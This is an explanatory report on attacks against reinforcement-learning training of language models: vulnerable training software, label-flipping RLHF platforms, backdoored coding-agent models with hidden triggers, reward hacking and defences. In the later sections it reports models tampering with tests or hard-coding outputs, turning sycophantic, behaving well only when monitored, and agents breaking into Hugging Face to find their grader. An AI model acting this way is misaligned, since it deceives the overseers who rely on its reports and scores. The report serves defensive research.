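In 2025 and 2026, security researchers reported serious flaws in several programs that developers use for this kind of training. Someone who poisons labels or prompts can affect the model only through PPO's updates, but an intruder on the training machine can change the updates themselves. Clipping, reward normalisation and the KL penalty are all calculations in the training program, so anyone who can change the program can remove them, or overwrite a reward just before the program computes the advantages. They can also make the log show the values of a normal run.

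An attacker can plant a backdoor after training by editing the model's saved weights. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that implanted a backdoor in an AI agent by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. The edited neurons detect a trigger and force the model to output the attacker's command. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which they could get through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. A developer could therefore complete a PPO run with honest rewards and still end up with a backdoored model.

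### Where data crosses between machines

A large system usually has generation servers that produce the rollouts and a trainer that updates the weights. A reward server runs the reward model or, in RLVR, the grader that checks answers. A checkpoint store keeps copies of the weights so that a run can resume after a crash.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used this kind of setup to train coding agents with GRPO. The Harbor framework ran each task in its own container, a sealed-off environment on the host machine. An inference copy of the policy worked on the task, and a test program scored the result. The trainer, SkyRL, then recomputed the token probabilities and updated the weights.

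In every round, the trainer sends new weights to the generation servers, and the reward server receives their answers and sends scores back to the trainer. Checkpoints move in and out of storage, and the starting weights often come from a public site such as Hugging Face. An attacker with access to any of these transfers can substitute false data. Some file and message formats also let the sender run code on the receiving machine.

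### Checkpoints that run code

Python programs often save data with pickle, a format that stores objects together with instructions for rebuilding them. Those instructions can call almost any function, so a program that opens a malicious pickle file may run the attacker's code. PyTorch, the usual library for training language models, has a safe loading mode that accepts only plain data such as arrays of numbers, and this mode became the default in version 2.6.

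LLaMA-Factory, an open library for fine-tuning language models, loaded one file without this protection. That file contains the value head, the small output layer that produces the single-number output of reward models and PPO's value models. MITRE's *LLaMA-Factory Remote Code Execution (RCE) Vulnerability* (2025) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-53002. According to OSV's *LLaMA-Factory allows Code Injection through improper vhead_file safeguards* (2026), the flaw takes effect when a user trains a reward model. LLaMA-Factory also accepted any PyTorch version from 2.0 onwards, so an installation could easily lack the safer default.

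Upgrading PyTorch does not fix a similar problem in verl, the training library used in some of the PPO and GRPO experiments on agents mentioned earlier. Large runs split the weights across many graphics cards, each of which saves its own piece, and a script later merges the pieces into one checkpoint. That script explicitly turned the safe mode off, according to *CVE-2025-50461* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. The attacker must persuade someone to download a malicious file and put it where the script will find it. Merging checkpoints is an ordinary task in any large training run, not only in reinforcement learning.

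It is unclear whether this flaw has been patched. INCIBE's entry names no fixed release and lists the affected version as 3.0.0, but the releases in OSV's database run only from 0.1 to 0.7.1. The number may be a typo for 0.3.0. Users can't tell from the entry whether their release is safe, so they have to check how their copy of the script loads files.

Hugging Face's Transformers library had the same flaw outside reinforcement learning. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1839* traces it to the file that stores the random-number generator's state, which lets a resumed run continue the same random sequence. A checkpoint folder contains several such minor files, so a developer who inspects only the weights could miss the dangerous one.

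### Graders and reward servers

The function verl uses to check whether two maths answers are equivalent, such as "1/2" and "0.5", passed text to Python's `eval`, which runs text as code. OSV's *verl's math_equal() Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution via Unsafe eval()* (2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-6878, as difficult to exploit, although exploit code is public. One answer normally comes from the dataset and the other from the policy, so a dataset supplier could in principle run code on the machine that computes the rewards without having an account on it.

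The developers of verl did not respond to the report. GitLab's *CVE-2026-6878* (2026) listed no solution in mid-May 2026, and OSV's entry still named no fixed version as of its last update in July.

The most severe of the four flaws, CVE-2026-25873, affected OmniGen2-RL, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's project for training an image model with reinforcement learning. Its reward server accepted requests from anyone who could reach it over the network and deserialized them with pickle, which can run code hidden in the data. An attacker could therefore take control of the machine that produces the scores without a password or a mistake by a user, so VulnCheck's *OmniGen2-RL Reward Server Unsafe Deserialization RCE* rates the flaw as critical. The server would be just as exposed if it supplied rewards to PPO.

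A second component, which forwards requests to the reward server, had the same fault, according to vuln.today's *Omnigen2 Rl*. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-25873* (2026) records that a patch for both has been available since 18 March 2026, the day the flaw became public. VulnCheck gives no range of affected versions, so users have to check whether their copy includes the patch.

| Flaw | Component | Specific to reinforcement learning? | Affected versions | Severity, out of 10 | Fix | Source |
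|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53002 | LLaMA-Factory's loading of the value head | Yes | Up to 0.9.3 | 8.3 | Version 0.9.4 | MITRE |
| CVE-2025-50461 | verl's script for merging checkpoints | No | "3.0.0" | 6.5 | None listed by April 2026 | INCIBE |
| CVE-2026-6878 | verl's maths grader | Yes | Up to 0.7.1 | 5.6 | None listed by July 2026 | GitLab, OSV |
| CVE-2026-25873 | OmniGen2-RL's reward server | Yes | Undefined | 9.3 | Patch of March 2026 | VulnCheck, vuln.today |

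These severity scores are a poor guide to the risk of reward tampering. The ratings for LLaMA-Factory and verl's grader both list the possible damage to data integrity as "low", but code running inside the reward-modelling process could alter the reward model, and code running inside the grader could alter its grades. Raters also disagree about the Transformers flaw. The official CVE record rates its integrity impact as low, while Red Hat and the US National Vulnerability Database rate it as high.

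### A platform that flips its users' labels

Besides having flaws like these that outsiders can exploit, the software may itself be malicious. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) studies a platform that offers RLHF as a convenient tool but secretly alters the preference data users give it. The platform uses a classifier to find preference pairs on a subject the attacker is targeting, swaps the labels on some or all of them, and then trains the reward model and the policy as the user requested. Users whose data covers other subjects get normal results, so testing the platform on an unrelated task would not reveal the manipulation.

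In the experiment, the user wanted to reduce hate speech. Entezami and Naseh took 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and their classifier found hate speech in about 1,550 of them, a quarter of the total. They flipped between 25% and 100% of those pairs, or 6% to 25% of all 6,192. They trained two small reward models, one based on DistilBERT and one on GPT-2, and measured how often each agreed with the annotators on test data.

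| Hate-speech pairs flipped | DistilBERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

If a quarter of the test pairs also contained hate speech, and the attack exactly reversed the model's preferences on those pairs, accuracy would fall to about 58%. DistilBERT's accuracy is close to that, while GPT-2's falls less than half as far. A user who saw 63% accuracy would have little reason to suspect an attack, because accuracy without the attack was only 67%, and the user would need a second, trustworthy platform to find that out.

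Entezami and Naseh then used the reward models to train three sizes of GPT-2, from 117 to 762 million parameters, with one pass of PPO. They scored the resulting answers with the unpoisoned reward model. The scores generally shifted downwards, most consistently when the platform had flipped every targeted label. The largest model's scores, however, moved towards zero.

This is direct evidence about PPO but weak evidence about the final policy. Entezami and Naseh show the distributions of scores but don't count hateful answers, and the reward model used as the judge agreed with annotators only about two thirds of the time. They acknowledge that they didn't tune extensively or do any human evaluation, and that the models were small even for 2025.

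A real malicious platform could probably do more damage with fewer changes. Unlike an annotator, it has access to the whole preference dataset, so it could flip the labels that have the most effect. It could also leave the labels alone and change the scores during PPO, which a user who inspected only the data would not detect.

### Poisoned models for coding agents

Training can also start from a model that someone else has poisoned. In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious code. Syros and colleagues, an overlapping team from Northeastern University and Microsoft, measured how well such an attack works. Their attacker publishes a fine-tuned model that seems useful. When a trigger appears in something the agent reads, such as a file, the model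 issues a harmful command, and the surrounding software executes it with the user's permissions. In the tests, the commands deleted the user's project, leaked the user's later commands or gave the attacker remote access.

The researchers planted the backdoor in Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters by supervised fine-tuning on about 2,400 solved coding tasks, plus 600 or 1,200 poisoned examples. They paired each poisoned example with a clean version without the trigger, which taught the model to behave normally in the same situation when the trigger was absent.

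With 600 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded in 33 to 63% of trials on code repositories from outside the training data, depending on the model and the command. With 1,200, it succeeded in 84 to 95%. In a test with one of the commands, it never worked on unfamiliar repositories when there were at most 10% as many poisoned examples as clean ones. The shares that worked are much larger than those in the attacks on preference data, but someone who owns the whole dataset has no need to keep the share small. The model issued the command without the trigger in only one of the twelve main conditions, in 5% of trials.

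Fine-tuning on this data made the models worse at programming, which might have deterred users, so Syros and colleagues added a short round of GRPO on 100 to 200 ordinary tasks. The table shows the models' average scores on two programming benchmarks and the success rate of the attack that leaks commands.

| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
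| 4B, before poisoning | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4B, after poisoning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after 12 GRPO steps | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, before poisoning | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9B, after poisoning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after 22 GRPO steps | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The smaller model regained at least most of its skill. The larger one hardly improved, except when the researchers left out runs that exceeded the time limit. The backdoor survived almost unchanged in both, and Syros and colleagues conclude that further training on good behaviour is not an effective defence. But the test was mild. It lasted at most 22 steps, and the ordinary tasks presumably never contained the trigger, so the reward could not penalise the harmful command.

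Nobody has repeated this experiment with PPO, but the usual KL penalty might well make matters worse. If RLHF starts from a poisoned checkpoint, the reference model is normally poisoned too, so the penalty pulls the policy back towards the backdoored behaviour. Syros and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero because the penalty would similarly have held the model near its damaged programming skills.

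Tests before release could miss such a backdoor. In one version, the model obeyed the trigger only if the agent software also offered a particular tool. The attack on the 9B model then succeeded in 95% of trials with the tool and in none without it, so an evaluation in software that lacked the tool would have found nothing. Reading the model's reasoning is more promising, because Syros and colleagues had to teach the models to mention the trigger in their reasoning before acting on it. When they left this out, success on unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% or less. Someone who read the reasoning could therefore notice the attack, but only in a run that contained the trigger.

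The developer's own data collection may also introduce poisoned examples. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes an attacker who controls a website that an AI agent visits while producing training examples. Hidden instructions on the site make the agent perform a harmful action, but the agent still completes its task, so the developer keeps the example as a success.

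### Has anyone altered the rewards of a real run?

No outsider is publicly known to have altered the rewards of a real training run. Researchers found the four software flaws and published demonstrations for at least three. In MITRE's record for the LLaMA-Factory flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rates exploitation as proof of concept. For OmniGen2-RL, vuln.today reports public exploit code but no known attacks. The malicious RLHF platform and the poisoned coding models are also experiments, and Microsoft has not observed attackers using Lazarus.

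Attackers have, however, broken into related software, with other aims:

- In November 2026, two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, contained code that stole login credentials for cloud and development services as soon as Python started, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*.
- Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe intrusions into AI systems that their owners had left exposed to the internet. The attackers stole credentials, secured lasting access and mined cryptocurrency.
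- The security company StepSecurity investigated an attacker who uploaded a malicious package to PyPI with a stolen publishing token. The attacker later used the same contributor's account to plant files in one of Microsoft's code repositories. The files ran code when a developer opened the repository in an AI coding tool.

The attackers in these cases wanted credentials and computing power. But stolen cloud credentials could also give access to a training cluster, and an attacker who changed rewards there would have good reason to stay hidden. Banerjee, who writes about AI infrastructure for a policy institute, points out that poisoned training data may leave no obvious traces in the finished model. The lack of known cases of such tampering is therefore only mildly reassuring.

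### Protections for each part

Developers can avoid the flaws in checkpoint loading by using a file format that can't contain code, such as safetensors, which holds only arrays of numbers and a description of their shapes. If they must use an older format, PyTorch's safe mode gives much the same protection. Neither helps if the model comes with its own program code, as some models on public sites do. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that is contained entirely in such code and searches for passwords and similar secrets while the victim fine-tunes the model. Developers therefore need to review that code or refuse to run it.

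A reward server should accept requests only from programs that prove their identity, and only in a format that can't carry code, such as JSON. Either measure would have stopped a stranger from taking over OmniGen2-RL's server, but the first also stops strangers from querying the reward model to find out which outputs it scores highly. Encrypting and authenticating the replies prevents anyone on the network from changing a score on its way to the trainer.

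A grader is safest in a container that has no network access or credentials and is discarded after each answer. Malicious text could still falsify that answer's score, but it couldn't reach the trainer or affect later scores. Harbor's containers, which Syros and colleagues used, provide this kind of separation between the tasks and the host machine.

Signatures protect data and checkpoints while they are stored or transferred. The trainer computes a short code, or hash, from each file it saves and signs it with a secret key, and every program that later opens the file checks the signature. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so an edit like Lazarus would fail the check unless the attacker has the key. Public logs of signatures make a stolen key easier to notice. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) recommends such logs for software modules, like those the signing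 service Sigstore keeps, and the same method would work for model files.

A signature shows who released a file, but the release may still be malicious. In 2024, investigators found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depended on. The attacker had added it after winning a maintainer's trust. The stolen publishing token in StepSecurity's case also made a malicious package appear to come from a legitimate source. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every checkpoint with the model its developer says it is based on. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes throughout the weights, while implanted neurons tend to appear as large changes in a few places. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can find such edits. The comparison is less likely to expose a backdoor like Kerkoporta's,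 because the attacker planted it by fine-tuning.

Reproducible runs make it possible to check the training itself. The developer records the code version, the hashes of the data and models, the random seeds, and every rollout with its score, on a system that the training machines can add to but not edit. An exact repeat of a whole run is expensive and often impossible, since graphics cards differ slightly in their arithmetic. Recalculating a sample of the scores on a separate machine is much cheaper. If an intruder has changed 1% of the scores, a random sample of 500 answers will contain at least one of them with a probability of

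$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 99.3\%.$$

The second machine needs its own verified copies of the reward model and grader. If it uses a corrupted copy from the training system, it will reproduce the false scores.

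## Can the model in training exploit its reward, and can the reward be hardened?

Recalculating scores does not reveal a reward model's own mistakes, because an untampered copy of the model makes the same ones. PPO tends to find these mistakes even without an attacker.

The model can exploit its reward because PPO responds only to the measured score, which is the true quality of an answer plus an error. An answer can beat the value model's prediction because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and PPO makes the answer more likely in both cases. The next rollouts then contain more answers like it, including some that the reward model may overrate even more. Over thousands of rounds, this becomes a search for high scores, whether or not the answers are good.

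In a poisoning attack, an attacker chooses which error to plant in the reward, and the attack fails if the policy never encounters that error. Reward hacking needs no attacker, because the policy exploits whatever reward errors it finds by varying the answers it already writes. These errors usually affect ordinary prompts, so a developer who reads ordinary answers has a fair chance of noticing the result. The same reading is unlikely to reveal a backdoor with a secret trigger.

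### Overoptimisation

If PPO continues for long enough against a fixed reward model, the measured reward usually keeps rising while the true quality of the answers peaks and then falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models. They then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

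The gold score closely followed a simple formula in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The gold score returns to its starting level at $d=e\,d^*$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than before PPO, although its measured reward may be the highest so far.

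Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$, so quality peaked later and higher. A larger policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

Random errors alone can't explain the fall. If quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of measured reward brings on average

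$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of quality. With equal variances, half of every gain is real, and quality never declines. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that the errors must have some other structure. One possibility is that they grow as the answers become less like the reward model's training data.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each possible answer's quality as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that a policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$ and a dataset of $M$ comparisons can improve on the starting policy by at most

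$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $pM$ grows from 10,000 to 100,000, the limit set by the data rises by only 11%. The same square-root-of-log pattern fitted their experiments well, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Those experiments used best-of-N and a related method instead of PPO, which spends far more KL divergence for the same gain, so their advice to let $K$ grow with $\log(pM)$ gives no exact stopping point for PPO.

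The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in models trained with DPO, so the problem is not limited to PPO. It adds that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but helps less each time.

### How easily a search finds errors

Open reward models make many errors even on readable text. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs containing a sound answer and one altered to exploit a known weakness. On average, they scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. One model did so in only 21% of pairs in a category called hedge stripping. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

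Reward model errors can be far more extreme outside ordinary language. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called TOMPA. An attack model writes an answer, and a fixed mapping turns it into gibberish by swapping its tokens for others before the reward model reads it. GRPO without a KL penalty then trains the attack model on the scores. The researchers used two mappings. One looks up the attack model's token IDs in the reward model's different vocabulary, and the other shuffles a vocabulary that both models share.

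They attacked two Skywork reward models with 8 billion parameters, one of which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The table shows the average scores on 100 test prompts and how often the gibberish outscored an answer by GPT-5.

| Text | Llama-based model, score | Outscored GPT-5 | Qwen-based model, score | Outscored GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
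| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, different vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

Random tokens scored badly, so the reward models do not simply overrate anything unfamiliar. The high scores came from particular patterns learned in training. Before training, text with a shuffled vocabulary scored −18.2 on the Llama-based reward model. Length also mattered, since answers with the different vocabulary scored about 7 on that model when cut to 1,792 tokens but more than 30 at the full 2,048.

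The attack needs only the scores, so anyone who can query a reward server could run it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary PPO, because a policy whose words go to the reward model unchanged has little chance of stumbling on such text. A KL penalty would also usually outweigh the reward gained. If the reference model gave each of 2,048 tokens a probability of one in 100,000, the divergence would be about 23,600 nats. At a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty would be 236 points of reward, far more than the 26 points by which the best gibberish beat GPT-5. At 0.001, it would be only 24 points, slightly less than that margin.

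### Faulty training environments

In RLVR, the weak point is the environment, meaning the tasks and the programs that check them. The arithmetic checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" had this weakness. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a more realistic case, in which a model writes programs and can see the tests that will judge them. The model can write a general solution, or it can hard-code the expected outputs or tamper with the tests.

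Llama-3.1-8B gamed the tests in 3.8% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and in 56.9% after standard PPO. Beigi and colleagues write that true performance fell below the fine-tuned model's, but in their main results the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose from 31.6% to 37.1%. PPO may well have taught the model both to program better and to cheat, in which case a developer who watched only the hidden tests would have seen progress.

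A model that learns to exploit its reward can also develop other bad behavior. When researchers trained a model specifically to exploit the reward in programming, its sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees) rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded it. They also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, which found that models that learn to exploit a reward can go on to behave well when monitored and misbehave otherwise.

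An agent with access to tools may also look for its grader. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Because this happened in an evaluation rather than in PPO training, it is not evidence of what PPO reinforces. But PPO would make similar behaviour more likely if it raised an agent's reward during training.

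### Finding the errors first

Developers can run the search themselves before PPO does, then retrain the reward model on what they find. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their version Adv-RM. They train an attack model to write answers that the target reward model $R_1$ scores highly and a second reward model $R_2$ scores very low. The attack model's reward is

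$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score of the starting policy's answers to the prompt, and $C$ is large enough that missing the threshold is always worse than reaching it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12, so the attack model is trained mainly to produce answers that $R_2$ scores low. Giving the two reward models equal weight cut the success rate from 93% to 16%.

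They keep an answer only if the two reward models disagree about it far more than usual. They pair about 1,000 such answers, labelled as rejected, with ordinary answers labelled as preferred. They then add these pairs to the preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, attack it, and repeat the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

The attack worked against three leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the higher-scoring answer was worse in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter model. Ordinary overoptimisation produced such answers in 18% to 24% of cases. An automated judge, Llama 405B, confirmed 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, so a developer who relies on another language model to review the answers could miss most such attacks.

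In runs using RLOO, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps with the retrained reward model, although its best quality was only slightly higher. The full procedure took 672 hours on A100 GPUs, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adv-RM misses any bad answer that both reward models overrate. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the policy worse, probably because the examples resemble each other.

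REFORM, from Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, needs no second reward model. To find bad answers with high scores, they train a policy on preference data with reversed labels, so that it writes bad answers. At each step, the policy proposes its five most likely next tokens, and the search picks the token $v$ that maximises

$$r(x,[y_{<i},v])+\alpha\log\pi^-(v\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

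where $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far and $\pi^-$ is the badly behaved policy. The first term looks for a high score and the second keeps the text fluent. A similar search with a well-behaved policy finds good answers with low scores.

Pathmanathan and Huang did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model had learned best, then retrained it from scratch with the new examples and correct labels. The dataset grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. That is two new examples for each selected pair, so either almost every search succeeded or the figure includes failures that their filter was meant to remove.

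On average, the new reward model was less easily misled by padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly more easily misled by capital letters. Its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on ordinary test pairs and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second dataset, but both changes are within the sampling error for 512 test pairs. After PPO with a REFORM reward model, Mistral 7B gave somewhat less harmful answers that were about as readable as before.

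REFORM adds little data, but its search calls the reward model five times per token. If the new examples average 100 tokens, producing 4,253 of them takes about 2 million calls. Fine-tuning the old reward model on only the new examples takes less compute than full retraining, but it reduced accuracy to 51.5%, barely better than chance. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that REFORM covers every way of rewording an answer.

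In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested how well protection against one attack carries over to others. They changed rejected answers step by step until the edited answers outscored the preferred ones, then measured the effect of combining four kinds of adversarial training.

| Attack on the reward model | Success before | Success after |
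|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and moved or repeated words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps chosen with the model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word swaps suggested by another model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The tests allowed up to 512 edits, so a high success rate partly reflects that large limit. Plausible word swaps still nearly always worked, but they took 83 edits on average instead of 49. When Tamber and colleagues trained policies with a REINFORCE variant, an automated judge preferred the hardened version's answers in 46% of comparisons and the ordinary version's in 39% to 43%. The hardened policies also stayed closer to the reference model.

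### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, so an error in one may not affect the rest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways to combine $k$ scores:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{unc}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k).$$

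Suppose one of five reward models overrates an answer by $z$ and the other four score it correctly. The mean score rises by $z/5$, which has no upper limit as $z$ grows. The worst-case score, which is the lowest of the five, does not rise. The uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance, changes by $z/5-0.16\lambda z^2$. This change is never more than $0.0625/\lambda$, or about 0.6 points for $\lambda=0.1$, so one faulty model can still inflate this score, but only slightly.

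The experiments used PPO on a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and five smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL coefficient of 0.01 prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced final performance. These results are from runs in which a quarter of the preference labels were deliberately reversed at random. Using five reward models instead of four made little difference.

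Training a reward model with 8 billion parameters took Bukharin and colleagues 32 A100 hours. Training five instead of one would raise their total for ordinary RLHF from 224 to 352 hours, not counting the time to score responses with the extra models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this training time by attaching several small output layers to one shared network and taking their lowest score. But errors in the shared network can affect every output.

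Weight averaging is another way to save compute. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) describes training several reward models and averaging their weights into a single model, so scoring takes no more compute than usual. If the models differ only in their linear output layers, the averaged model's score equals the mean of their scores. A large error in one model then still affects the score, though by less, and the developer can no longer see that the models disagreed. Beigi and colleagues did not include weight averaging in their PPO comparison.

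All these methods are less effective against errors the reward models share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles work better if their members come from separate pretraining runs than if only the fine-tuning differs, but even these ensembles did not stop some forms of reward hacking. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why with a theorem showing that, as an ensemble grows, its independent errors average out and the policy approaches the one that is best for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

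Disagreement is also a poor indicator of quality in ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between disagreement and true quality in answers from the starting policy, but a strong negative one (−0.70) in answers from their attack model. A penalty on disagreement may therefore add noise for most of a run and become useful only when the policy starts producing unusual text.

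### Screening answers during training

Beigi and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and add a small neural network, the Auditor, to classify whether each high score is deserved. The Auditor has 25 to 50 million parameters and takes as input the reward model's last hidden layer, which holds more information about an answer than the score alone.

To train it, they use PPO to train an attack model, the Hacker, which earns reward for high scores that the Auditor fails to flag. Not every high-scoring answer is an exploit, so they select examples with

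$$S=(1-C)\,G.$$

$G$ measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer from the dataset. $C$ is close to 1 if, in the hidden layer, the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does. $S$ is therefore large when the Hacker's answer scores well above the preferred answer but differs from the rejected answer in a different direction. Training alternates between the Auditor and the Hacker.

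In the final PPO run, the Auditor no longer changes. It gives each answer a probability $A$ of being genuine, and the policy receives the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma},$$

with $\gamma$ set to 2 or 3. At $\gamma=2$, an answer with $A=0.89$ keeps 79% of its reward and one with $A=0.21$ keeps 4%. The formula works only if rewards are positive, because multiplying a reward of −3 by a small number would raise it.

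The table compares this method, Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), with others on Llama-3.1-8B. The length column comes from a separate summarisation task, where reward models tend to overrate long summaries.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length, tokens | Gamed tests | Passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Standard PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
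| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble, mean score | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ARA had the lowest rates of sycophancy and gaming of any reinforcement-learning method in the table, and it kept nearly all of PPO's gain in helpfulness. The comparison with retraining is informative because both methods used the same discoveries. A retrained reward model stays fixed, and the policy can find new errors in it. The Auditor is also fixed during the final run, but it has already trained against the Hacker, which was trained to evade it. Beigi and colleagues assume that ordinary PPO puts less pressure on the Auditor than the Hacker did, which may not hold in a much longer run.

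The model still gamed the tests almost five times as often as it did before reinforcement learning. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length was little better than chance at recognising gamed tests, so developers need training examples of each kind of exploit.

The reported error rates may be too optimistic. For sycophancy, the Auditor misjudged 6.8% of one class of answers and 8.6% of the other. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit, was 0.82. Those error rates imply an AUC of at least $0.932\times0.914\approx0.85$, so the error rates and the AUC must describe different sets of answers. The procedure took about 72 hours on eight A40 graphics cards and needs access to the reward model's internal values.

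### Does hardening remove a planted backdoor?

None of these hardening studies tested whether a backdoor planted in a reward model would survive. Their procedures suggest that it often would, because they search for bad answers to given prompts, whereas the trigger in Rando and Tramèr's attack is in the prompt. Without the trigger, a backdoored reward model scores answers normally, so the search would not reveal the backdoor.

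If the developer happens to use the poisoned prompts in the search, whether Adv-RM finds the backdoor depends on what data its second reward model learned from. If both models learned from the same poisoned data, both overrate the harmful answer and the search misses it. If the second model learned from independent data, their scores differ sharply and the search can find the backdoor. Even then, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only about 5 of the 1,000 new training pairs would contain the trigger, compared with 212 poisoned pairs in Rando and Tramèr's dataset.

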